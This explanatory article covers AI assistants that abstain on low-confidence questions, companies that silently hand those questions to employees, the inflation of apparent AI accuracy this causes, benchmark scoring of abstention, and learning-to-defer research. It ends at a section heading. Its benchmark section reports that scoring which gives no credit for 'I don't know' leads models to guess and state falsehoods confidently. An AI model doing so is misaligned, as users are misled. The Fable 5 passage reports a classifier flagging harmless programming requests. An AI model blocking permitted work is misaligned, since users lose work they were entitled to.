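# How selective answering and silent human handoff distort users' trust in AI assistants

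## What selective answering and silent handoff are

In selective answering, an AI assistant answers some questions and withholds answers to others, usually those where it is less confident. Some companies combine this with handoff, in which a person answers the remaining questions. Suppose a customer opens a phone company's chat window and asks when a contract ends, how to switch on roaming, and why this month's bill is twice the usual amount. The chatbot answers the first two questions. Its confidence on the third falls below the company's standard, so the software sends that question to an employee, who looks up the account and types a reply. The handoff is silent because the reply appears in the same window and under the same name as the other two, with no sign that a person wrote it. To the customer, the chatbot appears to have answered all three questions.

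Real services work in much this way. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) describe a multinational telecommunications company where a team of employees stepped in whenever the chatbot could not reply. They call a chatbot and employees who serve customers together behind one chat window a "hybrid service agent". The company's customers read at the start that they were chatting with "Lisa, an automated chatbot", but they read nothing about the employees until the researchers ran an experiment there. Customers who knew from the notice that Lisa was not a person could therefore still think an employee's replies came from the chatbot.

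A handoff is silent only if the user does not learn of it, so one that happens within the same chat window is not necessarily silent. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Taobao, the main marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, customers who ask for human help reach an employee in the same chat interface where they began with a chatbot. These customers know to expect a person because they asked for one.

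### Four arrangements

A company that runs an assistant has to decide what becomes of the bill question, and it has four main options.

| Arrangement | What happens to the bill question | What the customer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The AI answers everything | The chatbot replies, however low its confidence | Every answer is the AI's, including the bad ones |
| Open abstention | A message states that the chatbot has no answer, and nobody else replies | The AI stood aside on this question |
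| Announced handoff | An employee replies, and the company tells the customer about it | A person answered, or may have answered, some of the questions |
| Silent handoff | An employee replies under the chatbot's name | Nothing distinguishes the employee's answer from the AI's |

Open abstention, announced handoff and silent handoff all involve selective answering. In the example, the AI gives the same two answers to the same two questions in all three cases. A handoff adds a person's answer, and a silent handoff differs from an announced one only in what the customer knows. Comparing the two kinds of handoff therefore gives the most direct evidence on whether concealment affects trust.

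Machine-learning researchers study abstention as selective prediction, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes as models abstaining when their confidence is low. A company that runs a service also has to decide who, if anyone, answers when the model abstains.

The timing of an announcement matters too. Gnewuch and colleagues tried both a warning in the welcome message that a human colleague may read the question and reply, and a message when an employee takes over. Only the message at the takeover lets the customer work out which answer came from a person. With the welcome warning alone, the customer knows that people work behind the chatbot but has to guess whether one of them explained the bill.

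### How the system decides who answers

In the simplest design, a program computes a confidence score for each question and compares it with a fixed cut-off, the confidence threshold. The software behind Lisa matched each message to one of a set of customer intentions, such as wanting to cancel a contract, and scored the match. If the score exceeded 0.95, the software sent a reply that the company had prepared for that intention. Otherwise the message went to an employee. The score concerned only how well the software had recognised the request, so a reply with a high score could still fail to solve the customer's problem.

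Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of all questions that the AI answers itself, and sends more work to people. The right setting therefore depends on staffing as well as on what the model can do. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had to choose a setting for a model that sorts wildlife photographs by whether they contain an animal. The model gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1. Scores near one end meant it was confident that there was an animal, and scores near the other meant it was confident that there was none. The researchers looked for a band of scores in which people were more likely to be right than the model. They tested pairs of cut-offs on photographs with known labels and kept the pair that gave the most accurate combined result, while capping the share of photographs that people would have to look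 at, which they set at 1 percent. An operator with the same model but more staff time could use a wider band, and the AI would then handle fewer of the photographs.

Systems can also hand off chats for reasons other than low confidence. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Taobao that sorts chats before the AI replies. Standard requests go to the AI, with an employee supervising, and the rest go straight to employees. While the AI is handling a chat, one monitoring program checks the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and another checks whether the request has moved beyond what the AI can handle. Either program can transfer the chat to the supervising employee, who can also step in unprompted.

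This kind of handoff can happen in the middle of a problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of a refund dispute in which the AI handles the opening exchanges and reports that the refund went through correctly. An employee then takes over, finds a service fee that the customer had not claimed, and returns the missing money. No message in the transcript marks the change, though customers may have known about it from elsewhere in the app.

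Handoff also comes in degrees, because the AI can write a reply that a person decides whether to send. When the software suggested a reply that scored below the threshold, employees working with Lisa could approve it, edit it, or write their own. If an employee approves the suggestion unchanged, the AI wrote the answer but the employee judged it to be right. A customer who credits the chatbot with that answer is partly correct, since the company's rule didn't allow it to go out without the employee's approval.

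Ni and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a customer may credit a person with words that an AI wrote. The Taobao employees in their study saw AI drafts that customers could not see, and could send a draft with one click, revise it or ignore it. How far a silent handoff misleads a user about the AI therefore depends on how much the human approves, edits or writes, and a count of handoffs does not measure this.

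### Trust in the AI and trust in the service

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as, roughly, the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as paying the bill because of the chat's answer that it is correct. On their account, beliefs about a system influence trust, and trust influences the intention to use the system, but circumstances such as time pressure also affect what the person does. Someone can therefore rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. For example, a customer may rely on a phone company's chat because the company offers no other channel.

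Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. For an AI that answers questions, the relevant capability is how often it is right, which varies with the kind of question. A customer may judge the chatbot correctly on contract dates and overrate it on bills. In Lee and See's terms, trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions rather than only those of the system as a whole.

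Appropriate reliance has its own standard, which *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, reduces to two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In practice, though, researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). Such a count doesn't show whom people trusted, which is the main issue with silent handoff. A customer who follows the advice about the bill may do so out of trust in the AI, in the phone company, or in neither.

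Silent handoff can distort a customer's trust in the AI while leaving their trust in the service, meaning the chatbot and the employees together, accurate. In the example, the employee's reply is part of the service's record, so the customer would be right to conclude that questions typed into this window get good answers. But if the customer concludes that the AI can explain bills, they are relying on an answer the AI did not give.

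This makes little practical difference while the employees are at their desks. It matters if the company sends them home at night and lets the chatbot answer everything, or if the customer carries the good impression over to another AI assistant that has no employees helping it. Lee and See suggest that people may need specific information about each part of an automated system before they can trust the parts separately. Under silent handoff, the customer does not know that the system has separate parts. Many customers may also hold no opinion about the AI and think only of "the chat", in which case there is not much belief to distort.

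### Who receives the hard question

Much of the research on handoff comes from learning to defer, a field in which researchers train systems to decide, for each question, whether the model or a human expert should answer. In the basic two-stage scheme in *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), a model either predicts or passes, and if it passes, an outside decision-maker decides. The model in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) also defers to "a downstream expert". *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes the scheme as a division of authority, in which the model abstains on the cases it defers and bypasses the human on the rest.

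Experiments that test this scheme with real people usually study the person who receives the hard case, and that person usually knows that the AI did not answer it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians to decide on treatment for patients with acute respiratory failure. About half worked with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. In place of each missing prediction they read "the model defers to you", and before starting they had to tick a box to confirm that they understood what this meant.

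In the phone example, the employee is like the clinician, receiving the bill question and knowing why. The customer is like the patient, who would be affected by the decision but whose beliefs about the AI are not part of the experiment. In customer service, the user is a third party to the handoff and may never learn that it happened.

The person who receives a deferred task usually knows that an AI handed it over, but there are exceptions. Bondi and colleagues note that the human answers in two earlier deferral studies came from people who didn't know about any deferral, and their own experiment varied whether participants saw a notice of it. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, covers work by Hemmer and colleagues on people who received tasks from an AI, some knowingly and some not. The uninformed person in these designs is still the one doing the expert's job, so what a customer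 who receives the answer comes to believe about the AI is a separate question.

This determines how far each kind of evidence applies. Learning-to-defer research can show how accurate a combined human-AI system is, which is relevant to trust in the service. Experiments in which a clinician or volunteer sees the AI decline resemble open abstention more closely, because a user who reads that the chatbot has no answer also knows that it abstained. That user may, however, lack the expertise to take over. The most direct evidence on silent handoff has to come from people who receive finished answers without knowing who wrote them.

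### Belief and harm

Whether silent handoff is a problem depends partly on whether hiding which answers came from people leads users to overestimate the AI's accuracy. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same answers to the same questions, tell only one group which answers people wrote, and then ask everyone how often the AI would be right by itself on each kind of question. If the uninformed group gave higher estimates, and those estimates exceeded the AI's real accuracy, concealment would have produced overtrust.

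The other question is whether this harms anyone. A customer can hold an inflated belief about an AI without being harmed by it. The phone customer could overrate the chatbot for years and still get every bill explained correctly, as long as an employee is there to do it. Evidence of harm would have to show people acting on the inflated belief, for instance by accepting a wrong answer that they would otherwise have checked. Concealment might also wrong a customer who judges the AI's accuracy correctly, such as one who typed something private believing that only software would read it.

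## How leaving out hard questions raises the accuracy that users see

When an AI stops answering the questions it often gets wrong, the accuracy users see rises, even though the model hasn't changed. If employees then answer those questions under the AI's name, the AI also appears to answer everything.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and risk

Rabanser traces the theory of selective answering to Chow (1957) and to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). Chow assigned a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and a fixed r to declining to answer. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is at least 1 − r. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 80 percent likely to be right. The confidence threshold in a customer-service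 chatbot applies this rule in practice, with the software's own score in place of the true probability.

El-Yaniv and Wiener described the system as a model that produces answers and a gate that lets each answer through or holds it back. Coverage and selective risk summarise how the system performs. Selective risk is the number of wrong answers the AI gives divided by the number of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is 1 minus this risk.

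Each confidence threshold gives one coverage value and one risk value, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence scores help predict errors, risk falls as coverage falls. Neither number means much alone, because a model with 95 percent selective accuracy might answer every question or only one in ten. For this reason, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not treat lower coverage as a failure without also reporting the corresponding risk.

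### A worked example

Suppose customers ask the phone company's chat 100 questions. Seventy are easy, such as when a contract ends, and 30 are hard, such as why a bill has doubled. The AI is right on 95 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones. Employees are right on 90 percent of the hard ones. For now, the gate sorts perfectly, passing every easy question to the AI and holding back every hard one.

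If the AI answers all 100 questions, it gets 66.5 easy ones and 15 hard ones right on average, so its accuracy is 81.5 percent. If it openly abstains on the 30 hard questions, it still gets 66.5 right, but out of 70, so its accuracy rises to 95 percent while its coverage falls to 70 percent. If employees silently answer the hard questions instead, they get 27 right, and 93.5 percent of the answers under the chatbot's name are correct.

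| | AI answers everything | Open abstention | Silent handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI answers | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct answers customers receive | 81.5 | 66.5 | 93.5 |
| Wrong answers customers receive | 18.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Accuracy under the AI's name | 81.5% | 95% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy under the AI's name, hard questions only | 50% | No answers | 90% |

Open abstention produces the highest percentage in the table, but it visibly leaves 30 questions unanswered. A customer who notices them could work out that the 95 percent applies only to some kinds of question, though people may or may not do so in practice. Silent handoff leaves no questions unanswered, and a customer who credits every answer to the AI will overestimate its overall accuracy by 12 points. The whole error comes from the hard questions, where the customer sees 90 percent accuracy but the AI's actual accuracy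 is 50 percent.

These figures assume that customers eventually find out which answers were right, but often they don't. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, point out that people who get no timely feedback cannot verify the advice, and that physicians and financial advisers are often in this position. Users who have to judge answers by how plausible they sound may credit the AI for wrong ones, which would push their estimate of its accuracy above 93.5 percent.

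### How large the inflation is

The example generalises. Let h be the share of questions handed off and k the AI's accuracy on the questions it keeps. Let a be the accuracy the AI would have had on the handed-off questions, and p the accuracy of the people who answer them.

- The AI's own accuracy is (1 − h) × k + h × a.
- Its apparent reliability under silent handoff is (1 − h) × k + h × p.
- The difference, which is the inflation, is h × (p − a).

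In the example, this is 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.50), or 12 percentage points. The AI's accuracy on the questions it answers itself cancels out, so the same employees raise the accuracy users see by the same amount whether the chatbot is excellent or mediocre on contract dates.

Since p − a cannot exceed 1, the overall inflation cannot exceed the share of questions handed off. A company that hands off 2 percent of its questions can raise the chatbot's overall record by 2 points at most. A small amount of hidden help therefore has little effect on the average, but the inflation on the handed-off questions themselves is still the full p − a. The inflation also varies by customer. If half of one customer's questions concern bills, that customer sees 92.5 percent accuracy from a chatbot whose own accuracy on the same questions would be 72.5 percent, an inflation of 20 points.

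The inflation disappears when the people are as accurate as the AI on the questions they receive, and it reverses when they are less accurate. Suppose the phone company installs a better model that would explain 96 percent of bills correctly, but keeps the old gate and the same employees. The accuracy recorded under the chatbot's name would stay at 93.5 percent, while the AI alone would reach 95.3 percent, so customers would underrate the AI. This can happen whenever a company hands off questions for reasons other than the AI's weakness, such as a customer's frustration.

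The size of the inflation also depends on what the AI would do with the hard questions if there were no employees to take them. The 12-point figure assumes it would answer them and get half right. If it declined them instead, it would give 66.5 correct answers per 100 questions, 27 points below the silent record. The 12-point figure applies to a customer who later uses an AI that always answers, and the 27-point figure to a customer who later uses one that declines hard questions and has no employees to take them.

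### What an imperfect gate changes

Real confidence scores do not cleanly separate hard questions from easy ones. Suppose the gate catches only 20 of the 30 hard questions and the AI answers the other ten, getting half of them right. Customers receive 66.5 + 5 + 18 correct answers, or 89.5 percent. The inflation is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 points. On hard questions, customers see 23 correct answers out of 30, or about 77 percent, still well above the AI's 50 percent.

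The same numbers give part of the AI's risk-coverage curve. Its selective risk is 5 percent at 70 percent coverage, 10.6 percent at 80 percent, 15 percent at 90 percent, and 18.5 percent when it answers everything.

Selective accuracy improves only if the gate finds the AI's likely errors, but silent handoff inflates the AI's visible record whenever employees do better than the AI on the questions they receive. If the company hands off 30 of the 100 questions at random, about 21 will be easy and nine hard. The AI's accuracy on the questions it keeps is then 81.5 percent, the same as on all 100, so abstaining at random would not improve its record. If employees silently answer the 30 instead, doing as well as the AI on the easy questions and reaching 90 percent on the nine hard ones, the record rises by 3.6 points.

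At the other extreme, an ideal gate would hold back exactly the 18.5 answers that the AI gets wrong. If employees answered 90 percent of those questions correctly, customers would see an accuracy of about 98 percent, almost 17 points above the AI's own. The company would also need less human work than in the original example, with 18.5 questions handed off in place of 30. Better gates are therefore good for the service and bad for anyone trying to infer the AI's accuracy from its record. (The 90 percent may be generous here, since questions that defeat the AI could be harder for people too.)

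Rabanser calls the distance between a model's actual curve and this ideal the selective-classification gap, and divides it into five parts: noise in the data that no model could predict, the limits of the model, errors in ranking, chance variation in small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the kind of input the model receives. The ranking errors matter most here because the usual methods of recalibrating confidence scores, a common repair, do not fix them. These methods adjust the scores so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time, but they keep the answers in the same order. Recalibration therefore helps the phone company choose a sensible cut-off, but the ten missed bill questions still outrank the same easy questions.

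A gate that uses the chatbot's scores for its own answers to decide which questions go to employees can fail without any visible sign when the input changes. If a company introduces a new tariff, for example, the chatbot may assign high scores to wrong explanations of it and answer questions that should have gone to employees.

### When accurate trust in the service is not enough

Customers' trust in the service as a whole can be accurate even when handoff is silent, since the chat does give correct answers 93.5 percent of the time, and nine times in ten on bills. This defense of silent handoff fails if customers use a different chat, if the company changes something behind this one, or if customers need to decide which answers to check, any of which can happen.

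Staff are the most obvious weak point. When the chatbot has to answer everything at night, overall accuracy drops from 93.5 to 81.5 percent. The number of wrong answers nearly triples, and wrong explanations of bills rise from 3 in 30 to 15 in 30. Overloading staff has a smaller effect. If hurried employees get only 70 percent of the hard questions right, perhaps because they approve the AI's drafts without reading them closely, overall accuracy falls to 87.5 percent.

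The company may also change the threshold, perhaps to save on wages. Raising the chatbot's coverage from 70 to 80 percent lowers its accuracy from 93.5 to 89.5 percent, and all of the loss is on hard questions. A customer's earlier experience is then outdated evidence of how accurate the chatbot is.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a real case of a moved gate, although the handoff was to another AI model rather than a person. The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that safety classifiers screened every prompt for certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which also flagged more harmless programming requests. Mercor, which runs a set of tests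 called APEX, found that the re-released model solved 54.8 percent of the tasks in its software-engineering test, about 10 percentage points less than in June. Its results on professional-services work hardly changed. A programmer who judged Fable 5 in June would therefore have overrated the re-released product, but a consultant would not have. The extra handoffs lowered the score because the substitute was weaker, so the inflation formula applies in reverse here.

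A customer who has received 27 correct bill explanations out of 30 may also trust another product built on the same model, but that product would answer only half of the customer's hard questions correctly.

The remaining problem is that customers may not know which answers most need checking, and it can arise even when the service runs as designed. The imperfect gate misses ten hard questions in every 100, and the AI gets five of them wrong. The chat gives 10.5 wrong answers per 100 in total. A customer who can recognise a hard question and knows which answers came from the AI could check just those ten and find five errors. A customer who doesn't know who answered can only pick from all 30 hard questions, and ten checks would find two or three errors on average. Both customers estimate the service's accuracy correctly, but hiding who answered roughly halves the number of errors that ten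 checks find.

If the system handed staff every question the model would get wrong, the company always kept those staff, and customers never used the model elsewhere, the inflated accuracy would not make the answers customers get any less accurate. A company can meet the first two conditions, but it can't control where else its customers use AI.

### Unanswered questions in model testing

People who compare AI models face the same problem more visibly, because they have to decide how to score the questions that a model declines. A company that publishes the share of chats its chatbot resolves has to make a similar decision. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave correct descriptions for 38.80 percent of the questions. Llama gave false ones for 30.00 percent and Gemma for 58.67 percent, and they declined the rest. Their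 accuracy is identical across all questions, but if only the questions they attempted are counted, it is about 56 percent for Llama and 40 percent for Gemma.

Most prominent benchmarks calculate accuracy over all questions, including those a model doesn't answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten of these benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can only raise the score. They compare this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, and argue that it is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Developers tune their models to score well, and a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

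"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for errors in the instructions. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a given level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This is equivalent to Chow's rule for deciding when a classifier should abstain.

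SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It reports accuracy on all questions and on attempted questions, and combines the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure. Wei and colleagues also suggested a score that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, builds on that suggestion. It instructs models to answer only if they are confident and tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. Its main score is the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

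Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined. This is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. A model that never abstains and gives no partly correct answers has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, even if it makes only one mistake in 1,000 questions.

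How well the phone company's AI appears to perform depends heavily on which score is used. The table compares its results when it answers all 100 questions with its results when it answers only the 70 easy ones.

| Score | Answers all 100 | Answers the 70 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| Correct, as a share of attempted questions | 81.5% | 95% |
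| Harmonic mean of the two (SimpleQA) | 81.5% | 78.2% |
| Net score, errors cost 1 point (AA-Omniscience) | 63 | 63 |
| Net score, errors cost 9 points | −85 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 100% | 10.4% |

The AI is right on half of the hard questions, so at a penalty of 1 point its gains and losses on them cancel out and the scores tie.

Current models can also rank differently depending on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised question set launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy across all questions, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. In the next table, "about" marks figures calculated from the published ones using the definitions above.

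| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly correct | about 10% | about 37% |
| Correct, among fully right or wrong answers | about 76% | about 93% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini was right much more often when it gave an answer. Suppose a company put each model behind a chat window and had experts silently answer the questions it left unanswered, with 90 percent accuracy. Customers would see about 92 percent correct answers under Gemini's name and about 77 percent under Fable's. They would conclude that Gemini knows far more, even though it answered fewer questions correctly on its own and needed nearly four times as much human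 help.

No single score can show which model is better, because the right penalty for an error depends on how much it harms the user. Models of little use can also do well on scores that reward abstention. Jackson and colleagues note that a model declining every question would have scored 0 on their original test, placing it fourth of 36. In September 2026 a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1 percent. A rate that low means that the model almost never gave a wrong answer when it did not know the right one. Overall score and hallucination rate can also rise together from one version of a model to the next. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent because it answered more often when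 uncertain.

Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model quality. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10 percent of the index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5 percent to 1 minus the hallucination rate. Because both figures are published, readers can apply their own penalty for hallucinations, which they couldn't do with a single combined score.

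The handoff from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 also occurs in model testing. When Fable 5 refused a prompt, testers using Anthropic's API could retry it on the older model or count the refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis (2026) included Opus 4.8's answers. When it announced that Fable 5 had the highest AA-Omniscience score so far, it disclosed that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 on 9 percent of the questions. The Fable 5.1 entry in the table above also carries a "Default Fallback" label.

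In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), another testing company, Vals AI, likewise used Opus 4.8 for the tasks that Fable 5 refused. Vals AI also published scores that counted each refusal as a failure, and the comparison closely fits the arithmetic of the phone example. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and its rank from second to 94th. In Vals AI's report on the successor, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the overall score again concealed a large effect on one kind of question. Counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered the overall score by only about 1 point, but on SRE Bench, where other models had helped with 195 of 262 tasks, the score fell from 22.90 to 10.69 percent.

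These comparisons are with a model that declines, so they correspond to the 27 points in the phone example, not the 12. They do not show how well Fable 5 would have answered the flagged science questions if Anthropic had let it, and it might well have done better than its substitute. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score based on those answers would describe a version of the model that the public cannot use.

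Unlike the phone company's customers, testers had logs that showed which model had answered, though these were not always easy to use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now records which model produced each response.

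## What learning-to-defer research optimises and leaves out

The phone company's gate compares the chatbot's confidence with a fixed cut-off, regardless of what the employees are good at. A learning-to-defer system estimates how likely the AI and the person each are to answer correctly, and sends the question to whichever has the better chance. Researchers judge such a system by the combined accuracy of the AI and the people. High combined accuracy is weak evidence that trust in the AI is justified, because the usual training method can make a model worse at the questions that people answer for it.

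### The objective

A learning-to-defer system consists of a classifier, which picks an answer from a fixed list, and a deferral rule, which sends each case to the classifier or to an expert. Training searches for the classifier and rule with the lowest average cost. A wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, whoever gives it, and asking the expert adds a charge c for the person's time. In symbols, the loss is

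L = average of (1 − r) × w + r × (v + c)

where r is 1 if the rule hands off the case and 0 if it does not, w is 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong, and v is 1 if the expert's answer is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag use this loss and treat c as an optional addition.

Under this formula, the best possible rule is to hand off a case when the expert's chance of being right, minus c, is at least as high as the classifier's. The phone company's employees are right on 90 percent of hard questions and its AI on 50 percent, so the AI should hand these questions off as long as an employee's time counts for no more than 0.4 of an error. If employees explained some kind of bill correctly only 45 percent of the time, the AI should keep those questions, even if it was right on only half of them.

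Learning to defer differs from Chow's rule mainly by accounting for how well the expert would do on each case. Chow's rule applies the same penalty whenever the model declines to answer. *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced learning to defer, gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about tumours without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. The paper also proves that the two approaches are equivalent when the expert's loss is the same on every case.

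Training methods work by making many small adjustments, and a count of errors is a poor guide for them because it changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore devised a smooth substitute. They add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers, and the model divides its probability among all the options. The substitute loss for each training example is

−log(probability of the correct answer) − s × log(probability of "defer")

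where s is 1 if the expert got that example right and 0 otherwise. Putting probability on "defer" thus pays off only where the expert is reliable. They prove that, if nothing limits what the model can represent, minimising this loss leads to the same decisions as minimising L with c set to zero.

In one of their tests, the more accurate team of classifier and human was the one whose classifier answered less often and looked almost perfect when it did. The test used CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about fifty people. The combined system was right on 96.29 percent of the images, compared with 95.22 percent for a simulated average annotator working alone. Its classifier answered 51.67 percent of the images and was right on 99.2 percent of those. In a rival method, the researchers trained the classifier without regard to the expert and then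 compared the two sides' confidence. That classifier answered 79.48 percent of the images and was right on 96.09 percent of those, but the pair's overall accuracy was only 95.09 percent.

### From one expert to a changing team

The early work assumed a single expert whose ability never changed. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), these substitute losses were first extended to several experts in 2023. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts makes the classifier worse at learning its own task, because it must also learn which expert to trust. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) trace such problems to putting answers and experts in one list, where they compete for the same probability. They instead give each expert a separate score.

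*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses how a few experts tend to receive most of the cases. It also describes a two-stage version of its method, which keeps the predictors fixed and trains only the deferral rule. A company that buys a finished language model and has employees handle the cases it defers would presumably have to use this version.

Without workload limits, a deferral rule could send every case to the best employee. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimate each expert's chance of being right on each case. A solver then assigns the whole batch to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's quota. In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average compared with other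 deferral methods.

Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, study people who are new to the system. They ask each newcomer to label a small set of examples, match the results to a known pattern of mistakes, such as confusing horses with deer, and then use a model trained for that pattern. The person labels every case and the AI revises the label, which they call complementing, as opposed to deferring. The "unseen users" in the paper's full title are these labellers, not the customers who receive the finished answer.

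The newest work deals with experts whose accuracy changes over time. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, let experts come and go and become more or less reliable, while the system learns only from whoever it consulted. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a person who warms up, peaks and then tires as cases accumulate. On CIFAR-100, a harder image set, their simulated experts peak at 80 to 100 percent accuracy and can fall towards 40 to 50 percent, below the AI's 65 percent. The researchers' system accounts for accumulated workload and keeps human work within a budget. It was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage tested, on all four image collections.

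*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) assumes no particular fatigue curve. Its deferral rule uses whatever the system has observed of the expert's recent right and wrong answers. The baseline is an ordinary learning-to-defer system that ignores time. For chest X-rays, the score is AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen image with a given finding above a randomly chosen one without it.

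| Task and simulated expert | Rule that ignores time | Rule that tracks drift |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, annotator with a sharp late decline | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Photographs, annotator with the smallest gain | 93.93% | 94.84% |
| Hate speech, steadily declining expert | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Chest X-rays, general cohort | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.806 |

The new rule's gains came from handing off more cases while the expert was accurate and keeping more for the model when the expert's accuracy fell.

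### Who the experts in these tests are

Most of these experts are simulated. *Predict Responsibly* uses a second classifier as the human decision-maker and gives it information that the first lacks. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) replaces between 10 and 50 percent of the correct labels with errors. Alves and colleagues criticise the common practice of simulating an expert who is perfect on some categories and guesses on the rest, since real mistakes depend on how difficult a case is. Their own analysts are more elaborate but also simulated.

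The drift experiments have similar limits. In the main tests by Mou and colleagues, an expert's chance of being right depends only on a case's position in the sequence. For the X-ray task, they also exaggerated the decline that a study of radiologists had found, so that differences between methods would show. To check the photograph results, they replayed 200 actual answers from each of three annotators. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated ones, although the smallest could be chance. This supports the method well for everyday photographs, but those annotators had labelled an ordinary mixture of images. An employee who receives only cases that are hard for the AI may tire sooner and err more often.

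The simulation in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the experts are always right. Making the same assumption about the phone company's service would overstate its accuracy, giving 96.5 percent instead of 93.5.

None of these experiments measures what the people who receive the answers believe about the AI. He and colleagues remark in passing that rigid deferral can erode user trust, but they measure accuracy and how often the system consults an expert.

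### An optimal rule can teach a false picture

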